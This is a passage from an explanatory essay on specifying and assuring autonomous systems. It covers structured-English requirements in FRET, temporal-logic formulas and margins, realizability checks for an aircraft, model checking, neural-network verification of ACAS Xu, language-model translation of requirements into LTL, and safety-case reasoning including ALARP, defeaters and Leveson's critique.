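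The new definitions also have a weakness. The one for sensor faults says that when a reading is out of range, the controller "shall satisfy SensorFaults". Because it has no timing field, the variable can become true long after the fault, and the definition doesn't require it to be false when the sensors are working. Luckcuck and colleagues acknowledge that FRET treats the name as an ordinary variable, with no link to its definition, and they propose adding one. Two years later, the IVOIRE Workshop slides *What Should I Verify?* (2024) still listed a refactoring framework under ongoing and future work.

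### What structured English cannot repair

A requirement can have an exact meaning and still be the wrong requirement. Engineers can use FRET to determine exactly which missions satisfy "at least 2 metres", but not whether 2 metres is enough, because FRET has no information about currents, stopping distances or the consequences of a vehicle hitting a pipeline.

The dressing robot shows how such numbers get into requirements. Chakraborty and colleagues started with 146 English requirements and ended with 117 distinct FRETish ones. "In a timely manner" became "within 30 seconds" in one requirement, and detecting potential collisions "with a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. These figures came from an expert's experience of dressing experiments in the laboratory, and they may look better founded than they are once they appear in a formal requirement. But a reviewer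 can at least object to a specific number, and probably should object to 0.9, which allows the robot to miss one potential collision in ten.

Translation can also lose part of the meaning. In English, one requirement was that the robot listen for the user's speech while playing audio, and another was that it stop the audio when the user spoke. Both became the same FRETish sentence, which requires the robot to stop the audio once it detects speech. Chakraborty and colleagues noticed that this sentence omitted the duty to listen. FRET would not have flagged the omission, because the sentence was well formed.

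The names in a requirement are a further problem. FRET treats `asset_distance` as just a number. Before anyone can check the requirement against a design or a program, they have to match that name to a signal in the software, as Giannakopoulou and colleagues explain. The obvious signal for the underwater vehicle is its own estimate of the distance. Choosing that signal changes a requirement about the real pipeline into one about the perceived pipeline, even though the wording stays the same.

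For a driverless car, "whenever pedestrian_ahead the car shall within 2 seconds satisfy braking" has an exact meaning only once someone has decided when `pedestrian_ahead` is true. Unlike a distance, which surveyors can measure, "pedestrian", like "pipeline", has no exact definition over camera pixels. People looking at the same scene may disagree about someone pushing a bicycle, a child in a pram or a worker half inside a manhole. The developer can write labelling rules for such cases and have several people apply them to test images, but the rules will also be in ordinary English and will not cover every scene.

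Requirements on the network itself can leave much of its behavior uncovered. One of Mavridou's examples requires a network's output angle to lie between -90 and 90 degrees. This is exact and easy to check, but a network that outputs zero for every image would satisfy it. Another example requires a network to be "robust to small perturbations in the image", which leaves someone to decide what counts as small. A network that never reports a pedestrian would also satisfy this requirement.

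## Writing requirements in temporal logic

FRET translates each FRETish sentence into a formula of temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with a few extra operators for stating when something has to be true. Few people read the formulas, but other programs can check them against a mission log, a design or software.

### Always, eventually and until

The basic version, linear temporal logic (LTL), applies to infinite histories like those of Alpern and Schneider. At each moment, a basic statement such as "the vehicle is outside the docking zone" is either true or false. For any statements p and q:

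- G p, "always p", is true if p holds now and at every later moment.
- F p, "eventually p", is true if p holds now or at some later moment.
- X p, "next p", is true if p holds at the next moment.
- p U q, "p until q", is true if q holds now or later and p holds at every moment before that.

People can overlook that p U q ("p until q") requires q to happen eventually. "The vehicle stays in the dock until the operator launches it", written with U, is false if the operator never launches the vehicle, even if it stays in the dock forever. The "weak until" operator, W, allows for this case because p W q is also true if p holds forever.

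The safe-distance requirement becomes:

G (outside → far)

Here "outside" means the vehicle is outside the docking zone, and "far" means it is at least 2 metres from every asset. The arrow means "if … then". A formula with an arrow is true whenever its left side is false, so the vehicle can come as close to an asset as it needs to when it is inside the docking zone.

LTL can express the order of events but not the time between them. "G (recall → F returning)" requires the vehicle to turn for the dock at some point after a recall signal, but sets no deadline. Metric temporal logic adds time bounds, so "G (recall → F≤10 returning)" requires the vehicle to turn within ten seconds. Many tools count samples instead of seconds, so for a log with ten samples a second, the bound has to be 100. If a team changes the logging rate without changing the formula, the time limit changes too.

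### Signal temporal logic and its margin

Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces the true-or-false statements with comparisons between measured quantities. In the version that Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) use in *ReasonSTL*, each basic statement is a function of the signals that must be at least zero. With d for the distance in metres to the nearest asset, the safe-distance requirement for a vehicle that stays outside the docking zone is:

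G (d − 2 ≥ 0)

A log either satisfies or violates this formula, and a margin measures by how much. The margin of a comparison at one moment is the value on its left side, here d − 2. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. G takes the smallest margin over the whole period, and F takes the largest.

The following log is invented for illustration:

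| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance d (m) | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| d − 2.0 (m) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

The smallest value in the bottom row is −0.1, so the margin is −0.1 metres and the log violates the requirement. FRET uses F instead of G by default when a sentence specifies no timing. With F, the same log would satisfy the requirement with a margin of +1.0 metres.

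The margin is the distance from the boundary between complying and violating. A log with a margin of +0.2 metres would still comply if every distance in it were wrong by 0.1 metres, which is useful to know when the sensor is imperfect. The margin does not measure how likely a vehicle is to violate the requirement. For example, one vehicle might always pass pipelines at 2.05 metres and never violate the requirement, while another keeps 3 metres away on 99 missions, with a larger margin on each, and hits the pipeline on the hundredth. Estimating how often a vehicle fails requires many missions, sampled in the proportions in which they will occur in use.

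The margin measures how close a vehicle is to meeting or breaking a requirement, not how much danger it is in. Suppose a vehicle must be either within the docking zone, which extends 5 metres from the dock, or at least 2 metres from a pipeline. If it is 5.05 metres from the dock and half a metre from the pipeline, its margin is the larger of −0.05 (for the zone) and −1.5 (for the pipeline). It counts as 5 centimetres short of complying, because moving that far towards the dock would have made its position legal. A requirement that combines distance with battery charge also compares metres with percentages, so someone has to choose a scale for each.

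The log also leaves out what happened between samples. If the samples are one second apart and the vehicle can move at 1 metre per second, it could have come as close as 1.65 metres between the fourth and fifth samples.

### Contradiction and realizability

Once the requirements are formulas, a program can check whether they contradict each other, meaning that no history satisfies them all. A stricter check is for realizability. A set of requirements is realizable if some system could satisfy all of them whatever the environment does, within the stated assumptions. Take two requirements for the underwater vehicle:

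- Within 60 seconds of a recall signal, the vehicle is at the surface.
- The vehicle never surfaces while a boat is overhead.

The two requirements are consistent, since many missions encounter no boat. But no vehicle can guarantee both, because a boat might stay overhead for the whole minute. The developer has to relax one requirement or assume that boats keep clear after a recall. If the developer makes that assumption, the safety case has to support it.

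In *Authoring, Analyzing, and Monitoring Requirements for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Aircraft*, Pressburger, Katis and colleagues used FRET to run this check on a NASA concept aircraft that lands on lifting rotors and cruises on its wings. The requirements covered the change from wings to rotors through two intermediate modes. The first version was realizable, but one of the histories that satisfied it had the aircraft switching straight from wings to rotors at about 120 knots. The researchers had specified when to change mode but had not thought to require the aircraft to stay in its current mode the rest of the time.

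They then added a deadline. The aircraft starts at 120 knots, loses at most 10 knots per time step, and can switch to rotors alone once its ground speed falls to 20 knots. A deadline of 10 steps was unrealizable but 11 was realizable, because slowing to 20 knots takes 10 steps and changing mode takes one more.

The researchers then added wind of up to 30 knots and expected the requirements to become unrealizable, since a strong enough tailwind would keep the ground speed above 20. The tool found them realizable, but in its example history the airspeed was negative, meaning that the aircraft was flying backwards. When the researchers ruled that out, the requirements became unrealizable even with 16 steps. Assuming at most 20 knots of wind made them realizable within 13 steps.

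These results depend heavily on what the engineers let the system control. Pressburger and colleagues let the aircraft choose its own airspeed, subject to the limit of 10 knots per step, so "realizable" did not account for engine power or weight. It means that some system could meet the requirements, though that system may be impossible to build.

Engineers can also use a formula to generate a monitor, a small program that raises an alarm when the running system violates the formula. Pressburger and colleagues ran three such monitors in a flight simulator. Once the wind exceeded its limit, the wind monitor stayed in alarm even after the wind dropped, because its formula was in effect "the wind has always been below the limit". They used a reset button as a workaround. No monitor can raise an alarm for a liveness property such as "the vehicle eventually docks".

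### Model checking an aircraft's decisions

A model checker explores every state a program can reach and reports any path that violates a formula. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of branches, so the method works best on small programs that make discrete decisions.

Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, applied it to the part of a simulated unmanned aircraft that decides when to taxi, cruise or avoid another aircraft. They wrote this part as a "rational agent", a program built from explicit beliefs, goals and plans, where a belief is just an entry in a database. They list 23 properties, drawn mostly from the Rules of the Air and from interviews with experts about good airmanship. With B for "the agent believes", the first is:

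G (B intruder → F B avoiding)

One formula requires that whenever the agent believes another aircraft is on a collision course, it eventually believes that it has switched to emergency avoidance. This formula represents three different rules, one of which requires aircraft that meet head-on to turn right. The formula omits the turn because a separate route planner handles it. It also sets no deadline, so the agent could switch after the collision. If the detection sensor fails, the agent never forms the belief that another aircraft is on a collision course, and the formula is true.

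Webster and colleagues state their assumptions beside the properties: the sensors are accurate, the planner produces good routes, and the flight controls follow them. In a safety case, each assumption would be a claim that needs its own evidence.

The strongest result came from a property that required the agent to delete every fuel reading eventually, so that it would never hold two at once. The model checker found a violation in under six minutes. After planning its taxi route, the agent kept the old reading and could later have approved a route for which it had too little fuel. Simulated flights had missed the bug because the aircraft always carried enough fuel. Ordinary testing easily misses bugs like this, which matter only in an unusual combination of circumstances. After the fix, the checker ran for about two hours and found no violation.

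Physical distances were harder to check. To verify that the aircraft stays at least 500 feet from others, Webster and colleagues had to add a model of how the two aircraft move. They checked one head-on encounter at sensor ranges from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet, in one-metre steps, and the rule held throughout. At the longest range, the closest approach was 1,129 feet in the model but 820 feet in a more detailed flight simulator. The model had let the aircraft turn instantly. With a realistic turn rate, the model's closest approach fell to 929 feet, and the rule still held. The model still overestimated the distance by 109 feet, which would matter if the margin were smaller.

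### What can be stated about a neural network

A simple neural network has no memory, so a formula about it needs no temporal operators. The usual form is "for every input in this region, the output is in that set". The best-known examples concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its original design used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small networks, totalling less than 3 megabytes, to replace it. Each network takes the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. It scores each of five advisories (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

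*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents ten properties of these networks and a method for proving them. The third property, in full, applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, on a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians (almost directly towards the aircraft) and flying at 960 feet per second or more, and the aircraft itself is flying at 980 feet per second or more. The property holds if "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score under these conditions. The table shortens the conditions for all ten properties.

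| | Situation | Required output | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| 2 | As in 1 | "Clear of conflict" not the worst option | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks |
| 4 | Intruder close ahead, moving away but slower | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks |
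| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved for 1 network |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 network |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | No answer |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, last advice "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, last advice "weak right" | "Strong left" | Proved for 1 network |
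| 10 | Intruder far away, last advice a strong turn | "Clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 network |

Of the two false properties, the eighth exposed a real mismatch with the lookup table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining. The second failed because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. This behavior was later judged acceptable, so the property itself was wrong. The program that produced the proofs used rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues note that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee correct answers.

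The 41 proofs for the first property took about four and a half days of computing in total, for networks with 300 nodes each. Since then, verification tools have begun competing in an annual contest. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 round had 8 teams and 25 sets of test problems. By the 2026 round, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the organisers were running every tool on standard hardware, with standard file formats for networks and properties. The contest compares tools on scale and speed, using properties that have already been written. In a real project, writing a property may be harder than verifying it.

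Proving all ten properties would not show that the aircraft avoid each other, because each property concerns a single piece of advice and a collision results from a long sequence of advice and movement. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the full loop of advice and movement and found the system unsafe, even though they assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight.

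### Local robustness and the missing definition of a pipeline

The ACAS Xu properties could be written as formulas because the inputs were physical quantities and the lookup table already contained the right answers. Neither is true of a network that recognises pipelines in images, so nobody can write "for every image that contains a pipeline, the output is 'pipeline'" as a formula.

Researchers have therefore concentrated on a property that doesn't require the right answer. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if:

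for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ, the network gives x and x′ the same label

The condition on x′ means that no single input value, such as the brightness of one pixel, changes by more than δ. At one of the five points they tested on an ACAS Xu network, they proved robustness for δ = 0.025 and found a counterexample for δ = 0.05. The robustness requirement is an exact statement that a program can prove, and it covers even the worst change an attacker could choose within the limit.

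The value of a robustness proof in a safety case is doubtful. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, object that developers can't list in advance all the images a vehicle will meet, and that the choice of δ is arbitrary. Distance between pixel values is also a poor guide to what people see, since two images equally far from an original can look completely different. They conclude that they "fail to see the claim" that such a proof would support. That seems slightly too harsh, since the proof does rule out one kind of failure by showing that the label stays the same near the images tested. It doesn't show that the label is correct, however.

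It may be more useful to state a bound on the perception error as an assumption. Let e be the vehicle's estimate of its distance d from the nearest asset. If e is always within 0.3 metres of d, and the control software always keeps e at 2.3 metres or more, then d is always at least 2 metres. Engineers can try to prove that the software keeps e in this range, but they need real-world measurements to check that e is accurate, which includes checking that the vehicle notices the asset.

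### Language models as translators

Writing formulas takes training that most engineers don't have, so researchers have tried using language models to write them. The best recent results are for commands to robots. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) tested two leading models in November 2026 on three sets of English sentences. A translation counted as correct if a program called SPOT found it logically equivalent to the reference formula.

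| Sentences | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tasks at numbered locations | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Sentences with nested temporal operators | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Commands to a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% |

Real requirements are messier than commands. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six somewhat older models translate 15 requirements from published specification documents, five times each. The share of single attempts that were correct ranged from 63 per cent for GPT 5-mini to 83 per cent for GPT 5.2. Only two of the recorded errors were syntax errors. The most common errors were leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases), defining a basic statement badly (29) and writing a formula that could be true when the system violated the requirement (23).

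One requirement that produced this last kind of error allowed manual override except under two special conditions, and only 17 per cent of attempts got it right. A typical wrong answer had the form "G (if neither condition holds, then override is permitted next)". This formula looks sensible but doesn't forbid override under the special conditions, as the requirement was meant to. When either condition holds, the left side of the implication is false, so the implication is true whether or not the system permits an override.

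Numbers and names cause further errors. To turn "within half an hour, above 10,000 feet and at 200 knots or more" into STL, a model has to convert the values to 1,800 seconds, 3,048 metres and 102.89 metres per second. On requirements like this, Ye and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 matched the reference formula exactly in 26 per cent of English cases. Human judges, who accepted equivalent formulas, passed 53 per cent of a sample, so automatic matching can be much too strict. The general-purpose models often invented operators, made conversion mistakes or confused signals. Accuracy also drops when a formula has to use the names already defined for a system. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that a specialised translator reached only 27.8 per cent in this case, and that the general-purpose models, which were old by then, did worse.

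Some researchers use the language model only for the part of the translation it does well. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) has the model break a requirement into a tree of conditions and responses, which a fixed set of rules turns into LTL. On real aerospace requirements, every formula was well formed and 88.4 per cent had the right meaning. *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* (2026) describes a similar system that first rewrites each requirement as a templated sentence with slots for mode, condition, timing and action. These slots are close to the fields of FRETish, and an engineer who can't read LTL can check them.

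Somebody has to check the translation, because a project that needs a translator has no reference formula to compare it with. Asking the model several times and looking for agreement is a weak test, because GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model in Newcomb and Ochoa's study but also the least consistent, partly because it wrote the same meaning in different ways. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend reading the model's explanation alongside a timeline drawing of the formula, and taking special care with "if … then". Engineers can also test the formula on example histories, and *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) supplies some with its test sentences for this purpose. For the underwater vehicle, an engineer could write down a few short missions, decide which ones the requirement should forbid, and run the formula on each. One should be the mission in which the vehicle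 drifts to 1.5 metres from a pipeline that it never recognised.

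## Arguing that meeting the requirements makes the system safe

Suppose engineers prove that an underwater vehicle's software always keeps it at least 2 metres from a pipeline, and sea trials show that its sensors are accurate enough for the proof to apply. The vehicle then meets one of its requirements, but its safety also depends on whether 2 metres is far enough and whether the requirements cover other hazards, such as hitting a diver.

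Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, breaks the case for a critical system into four claims:

- The requirements satisfy the customer's intent.
- The assumptions correctly describe the world.
- The specification satisfies the requirements, given the assumptions.
- The implementation satisfies the specification, given the assumptions.

DO-178C, the standard guidance for aircraft software, lists 71 objectives that may need evidence. Rushby notes that the guidance deals only with the specification and the implementation. A developer could therefore meet all 71 objectives with software that correctly implements its specification, even if the specification gives the wrong distance to keep.

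### Replacing a property with requirements

In their 2021 templates, Bloomfield and colleagues set out the step from requirements to safety. The author of the safety case replaces one claim with another and adds a side claim to justify the exchange:

- Original claim: the vehicle has property P.
- Replacement: the vehicle meets the requirements R.
- Side claim: R captures P.

Tests and proofs support the replacement but not the side claim. To support the side claim, the author has to show that R is well-defined (clearly expressed and feasible), complete (it addresses every safety issue, from deployment to disposal) and valid (meeting it reduces the risk to an acceptable level).

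Bloomfield and colleagues describe the original claim and its replacement as equivalent, but a safety case only needs to show that any vehicle that meets R has P. If R is stricter than P, the vehicle still has P, though it may cost more than necessary. The dangerous error is making R too weak, because a vehicle could then meet R without having P.

When P is "acceptably safe", the templates define it as having met all safety requirements well enough for the responsible people to sign them off. This definition alone would make the argument circular, because being safe would mean meeting the requirements. The argument avoids circularity only because sign-off normally also depends on showing that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

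### Well-defined

A well-defined requirement is unambiguous, feasible, consistent with the others and possible to verify. Engineers can trace it back to somebody's need and forward to a part of the design and to tests. Evidence that a requirement is well defined includes the minutes of a review by qualified people and the use of formal notation or restricted language. FRETish and temporal logic therefore support only this part of the side claim, and they may make the rest harder to check. Leveson and Thomas (2023), in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, warn that formal languages can exclude experts from other fields who might have noticed that a requirement was wrong. For example, a diver could object to a sentence about 2 metres but might not understand it as a formula.

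Bloomfield and colleagues derive most of the detailed requirements for a learned component from its training data. A well-defined set of images has correct labels and boxes that fit closely and consistently around objects. The images should also represent the conditions in which the vehicle will work, although developers may include extra examples of rare events.

Bloomfield and colleagues compare training data to a design model from which a tool generates program code. The comparison overstates what training data guarantees, because a correct code generator reproduces the model's behaviour for every input. In Micouin's form, a labelled image is a requirement whose condition is "when the input is exactly this image". A hundred thousand such requirements don't specify the output for any other image, and the trained network may get some of the original hundred thousand wrong. Developers therefore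 need a separate performance requirement with a threshold, such as the minimum share of pipelines the network must recognise in images outside its training data.

### Complete

To show that no requirements are missing, developers using the templates check three sources: the hazard analysis, safety laws and standards, and other rules that affect safety indirectly. Privacy law, for example, may limit which images a developer can keep for training. The main evidence is a table that matches each known hazard to the requirements that address it.

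Such a table can reveal an identified hazard that has no requirement, but not a hazard that nobody identified. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes a fertiliser plant where an experienced team's hazard study produced 436 actions but missed the need to cut off a gas supply when one of the reactors shut down. The omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that nobody can claim completeness with certainty except in trivial cases. They suggest using simulation to find unidentified hazards, but it can only turn up unexpected combinations of events among the things that somebody built into the simulator.

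Learned components make the problem worse in two ways. First, developers have few proven standards to check against. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, published a set of objectives for autonomous systems but cautioned that they were not yet "proven through use". Second, the hazard analysis also has to cover the training data, which will include only the dangers that someone thought of. If the vehicle could injure a diver because the network mistakes the diver for a large fish, the data need pictures of divers in the poor light and awkward positions in which they work.

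### Valid, tolerable and ALARP

Requirements are valid if meeting them makes the risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A risk is tolerable if it is below the highest level that society or the regulator will accept. Under ALARP, the developer must reduce the risk further wherever that is reasonable. The idea comes from British law. According to Peter Wilkinson's review of Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), courts had long interpreted "so far as is reasonably practicable" in compensation cases before health and safety legislation applied the phrase to employers generally in the 1970s.

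The developer must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a better sonar would cut the chance of the vehicle killing a diver from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 100,000. Over ten years it would prevent 0.0009 deaths on average. If the developer values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is worth £1,800. A £3,000 sonar costs more than the benefit but not grossly more, so the developer should fit it. A £200,000 sonar costs over a hundred times the benefit, so the developer could reasonably leave it out.

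A risk can pass one test and fail the other. A vehicle with a tolerable risk still fails ALARP if the developer left out the £3,000 sonar. If the risk is still intolerable with every practicable measure in place, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest not deploying the vehicle.

This reasoning needs probabilities of harm, and measurements of a neural network rarely provide them. Suppose the network misses a pipeline in 2 per cent of test images, and the vehicle will hit the pipeline if the network misses it in ten images in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of this is 0.02 to the power of 10, or about 1 in 100 million billion. If the misses all come from silt, which affects all ten images alike, the chance could be close to 2 per cent, even though the test score is the same. The developer also cannot easily estimate how much an improvement, such as a second network to check the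 first, would reduce the risk without knowing how often both networks would miss the same pipeline.

Validity also depends on how people behave. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a developer who assumes that pedestrians always use crossings. People may act differently around a vehicle once they know it has no driver, so evidence about their behaviour near ordinary vehicles may not be enough.

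### Passing one test and failing another

An appendix to the templates lists eight typical high-level requirements for an autonomous system. Some of them show why the side claim needs all three parts. "Involved persons" are the people who deploy and maintain the system, and everybody else is "non-involved". The figure in the third row is invented and does not come from the appendix.

| Requirements | Passes | Fails |
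|---|---|---|
| Provide a safety case for the system | Well-defined: anyone can check whether the document exists | Valid: a document does not lower the risk by itself |
| Reduce the risk of injury or death to involved persons, and limit it for non-involved persons, until it is tolerable and ALARP | Complete and valid: they cover everyone and every kind of accident | Well-defined: an engineer cannot derive a test from them |
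| The same, but with a limit of one death or serious injury per vehicle per year | Well-defined and complete | Valid: nobody would tolerate that risk |
| Only the requirement about involved persons | Valid for the maintenance crew | Complete: it leaves out the public |

The last row depends on judging validity only for the risks the requirements address. If "valid" meant that the total risk was acceptable, a set of requirements that ignored the public could never be valid, and completeness would not need its own claim. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the three parts overlap somewhat but keep them separate so that reviewers look for each kind of fault.

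The two requirements in the second row also illustrate a trade-off. Meeting them indisputably makes the system acceptably safe, because they merely restate that claim. But they become useful once engineers have broken them down into distances, speeds and error rates, any of which could be wrong.

### Meeting the requirements now and later

The templates split the claim that the system meets its requirements into two claims, one for the day of deployment and one for the years afterwards. UK defence safety cases often have a similar structure, with one part for the requirements, one for the design and one for operation.

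The later years of a system's life matter more when the system is autonomous. Developers may update it often, and a network retrained in June is a different component from the one they tested in March, even if the hull, the camera and the requirements are the same. The surroundings also change, for example when other operators bring their own vehicles into the same water. There may also be no human operator present to manage the remaining risks.

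*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) attaches measurements called safety performance indicators to the claims in a safety case. Ordinary evidence supports a claim before approval, while an indicator is meant to detect whether the claim has since become false. Some indicators count harm directly, such as crashes and near misses. Others, such as how often perception fails, may give an earlier warning. For the underwater vehicle, a good indicator would be the share of charted pipelines that it recognises on each survey. Because the chart comes from other surveys, this comparison can reveal misses that don't show up in the vehicle's own log.

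At launch, the vehicle should satisfy every indicator, but there is too little data for much confidence in the result. Wagner and Carlan expect confidence to grow with use, and say a violation should trigger a response that may include grounding the fleet. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a cautious version of this for new systems, in which the developer starts with restricted operation to gather evidence. The safety case has to justify exposing people to the extra risk in the meantime.

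### Working through a defeater

Rushby distinguishes hazards, which threaten the system, from defeaters, which threaten the argument. For the underwater vehicle, a strong current is a hazard, while the possibility that nobody measured the current properly is a defeater.

Some defeaters are reasons to think a claim is false, such as a trial in which the vehicle loses power and fails to surface. Others, which logicians call undercutting defeaters, weaken the support for a claim that may still be true. For example, the pool trials of the drop weight gave weaker support because they were done without barnacles. Bloomfield and colleagues collected defeaters of the requirements and the architecture at two workshops with outside experts.

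The first entry in their table for requirements is that engineers may be unable to trace requirements into a learned component. Suppose the vehicle has to recognise pipelines that are half buried in silt. Its safety case includes the claim that the requirements are well-defined, supported by the minutes of an expert review. Engineers can trace the pipeline requirement back to the inspection company's needs and forward to 400 training images and 50 test images, but not to any particular part of the network. If the network passes all 50 tests, they know that it recognises those 50 pipelines, but they cannot examine its workings to find out whether it would recognise others.

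Engineers using the templates address this defeater with more testing and more precise requirements. For example, they might test the network with different depths of silt and find that it becomes unreliable when less than a third of the pipe is visible. They would then restrict the requirement to pipelines that are at least a third exposed and tell operators about the limit. In the safety case, two ordinary claims, each with its own evidence, replace the defeater. The first is that every requirement has enough tests, and the second is that the requirements make clear what the network cannot recognise.

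Some doubt remains because the test set can't include every silty pipeline. The rebuttal also changes the developer's claim about the vehicle, which affects other parts of the case. The vehicle could still hit deeply buried pipelines, so the list of requirements is now incomplete until the engineers add one that keeps the vehicle away from them.

There is no obvious place to stop raising doubts, since a sceptic could go on to question the competence of the reviewers who listed the defeaters. Rushby requires the developer to have considered everything so thoroughly that no new information could change the conclusion. Bloomfield and colleagues require only a judgment that the remaining doubts are no longer significant, and regard quantifying them as a matter for research.

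### Organising the case by property, hazard or activity

A safety case for the underwater vehicle could have a branch for each of its four properties. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) starts from hazards instead. The developer describes the operating context, identifies its hazardous scenarios and argues that a "safe operating concept", a specification of safe behaviour, deals with all of them. SACE leaves learned components to AMLAS, related guidance that follows the order of development from requirements and data through training and verification to deployment. The framework that Wagner and Carlan built on the UL 4600 standard rests on three claims: that the organisation is trustworthy, that the design is safe, and that the operator deals with hazards discovered in use.

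A reviewer would encounter the same weakness in different places in these structures. In a case organised by property, a network that misses pipelines undermines "no missed assets", "safe distance" and "no collision". If different engineers write the three branches, they may not notice that all of them rely on the same network. A case organised by hazard would have a single scenario in which the vehicle approaches a pipeline without recognising it, with all the protections against it in one place. In a case organised by activity, the reviewer would encounter the problem when checking whether the training images included half-buried pipelines. Developers produce that kind of evidence as they work, so it takes relatively little extra effort, but a careful process can still produce a poor network.

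The property has an advantage over the list of hazards because "no collision" covers collisions from any cause, including causes nobody foresaw, while a case organised by hazard has no branch for an unforeseen hazard. SACE also has an advantage, because one of its two main claims is that the system stays safe outside its intended operating context. Anyone who limits a requirement to good visibility and forgets about murky water would have to address the omission when supporting that claim.

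In practice, the approaches overlap a good deal. Bloomfield and colleagues rely on hazard analysis to show that the requirements are complete, and Hawkins and colleagues turn their hazardous scenarios into requirements.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety "emerges" from the interactions among a system's parts, including its operators and managers. Accidents can therefore happen even when every part works as its designers intended. If she is right, a developer could show that each part has every required property and still have a dangerous system.

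Leveson illustrates this with the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which unexpectedly reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. Liquid in a neighbouring vessel then rose too high, and an automatic system closed the line to the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas, to keep the liquid out. This also trapped the gas. The protective devices all worked as designed, but the pressure rose faster than the relief valves could release it, and the reactor exploded.

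The plant's protection system met a clear, testable requirement, "Liquid never enters the flare." The underwater vehicle could also meet its requirements and still have an accident. Dong and colleagues suggest that it stay farther from an object when its recognition is uncertain. But objects are harder to recognise from farther away, so the vehicle could become less certain as it retreats, keep retreating, and back into an oil rig leg that its camera can't see. This could happen even if the network reported its uncertainty correctly and the planner followed its instructions.

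The objection is strongest against arguments that reason from the parts to the whole. "No collision" is a property of the whole vehicle, and backing into the rig violates it. Leveson's own method relies on such properties, treating them as constraints on the system's behaviour, for example that the pressure in a reactor must never exceed a set value. Both sides can therefore agree on what to require of the whole system, but they disagree about whether a developer who has broken that requirement down into requirements for the parts can trust the result. Rushby partly supports Leveson, since he thinks unexpected behaviour in a component or a neighbouring system causes violations more often than conflicts among the requirements do.

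Stating the right property at Moerdijk would not have revealed the danger, because everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had shown this for the original catalyst, but its composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. A safety case could have recorded the belief as an assumption and required a new test after any change to the catalyst. Leveson similarly recommends using an indicator that warns when an assumption behind the design no longer holds.

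Leveson also objects to safety cases more broadly, and opposed basing US regulation on them in the 2011 paper that Wilkinson reviewed and in later writing. One reason is confirmation bias, since people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. After a British military Nimrod aircraft crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, the accident report concluded that its safety assessment had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe when it should have looked for unsafe features.

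Wilkinson, a former UK offshore safety regulator, agrees that the bias is real but says a strong regulator counters it by challenging the case. He adds that it is just as hard to show that following detailed rules makes a system safe. But a regulator needs time and skill to challenge a case. At Moerdijk, according to Leveson, inspectors mostly made a few spot checks and confirmed that the company had the right written procedures. Another remedy is to look for defeaters, which works better if some of the people doing it have no stake in the outcome.

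Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani try to combine the two approaches in *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*. They use STPA, Leveson's hazard analysis method, to find unsafe interactions and a conventional safety argument to present the results. This seems sensible because a diagram of claims is a poor tool for finding hazards, and a hazard analysis does not show why the remaining risk is acceptable.

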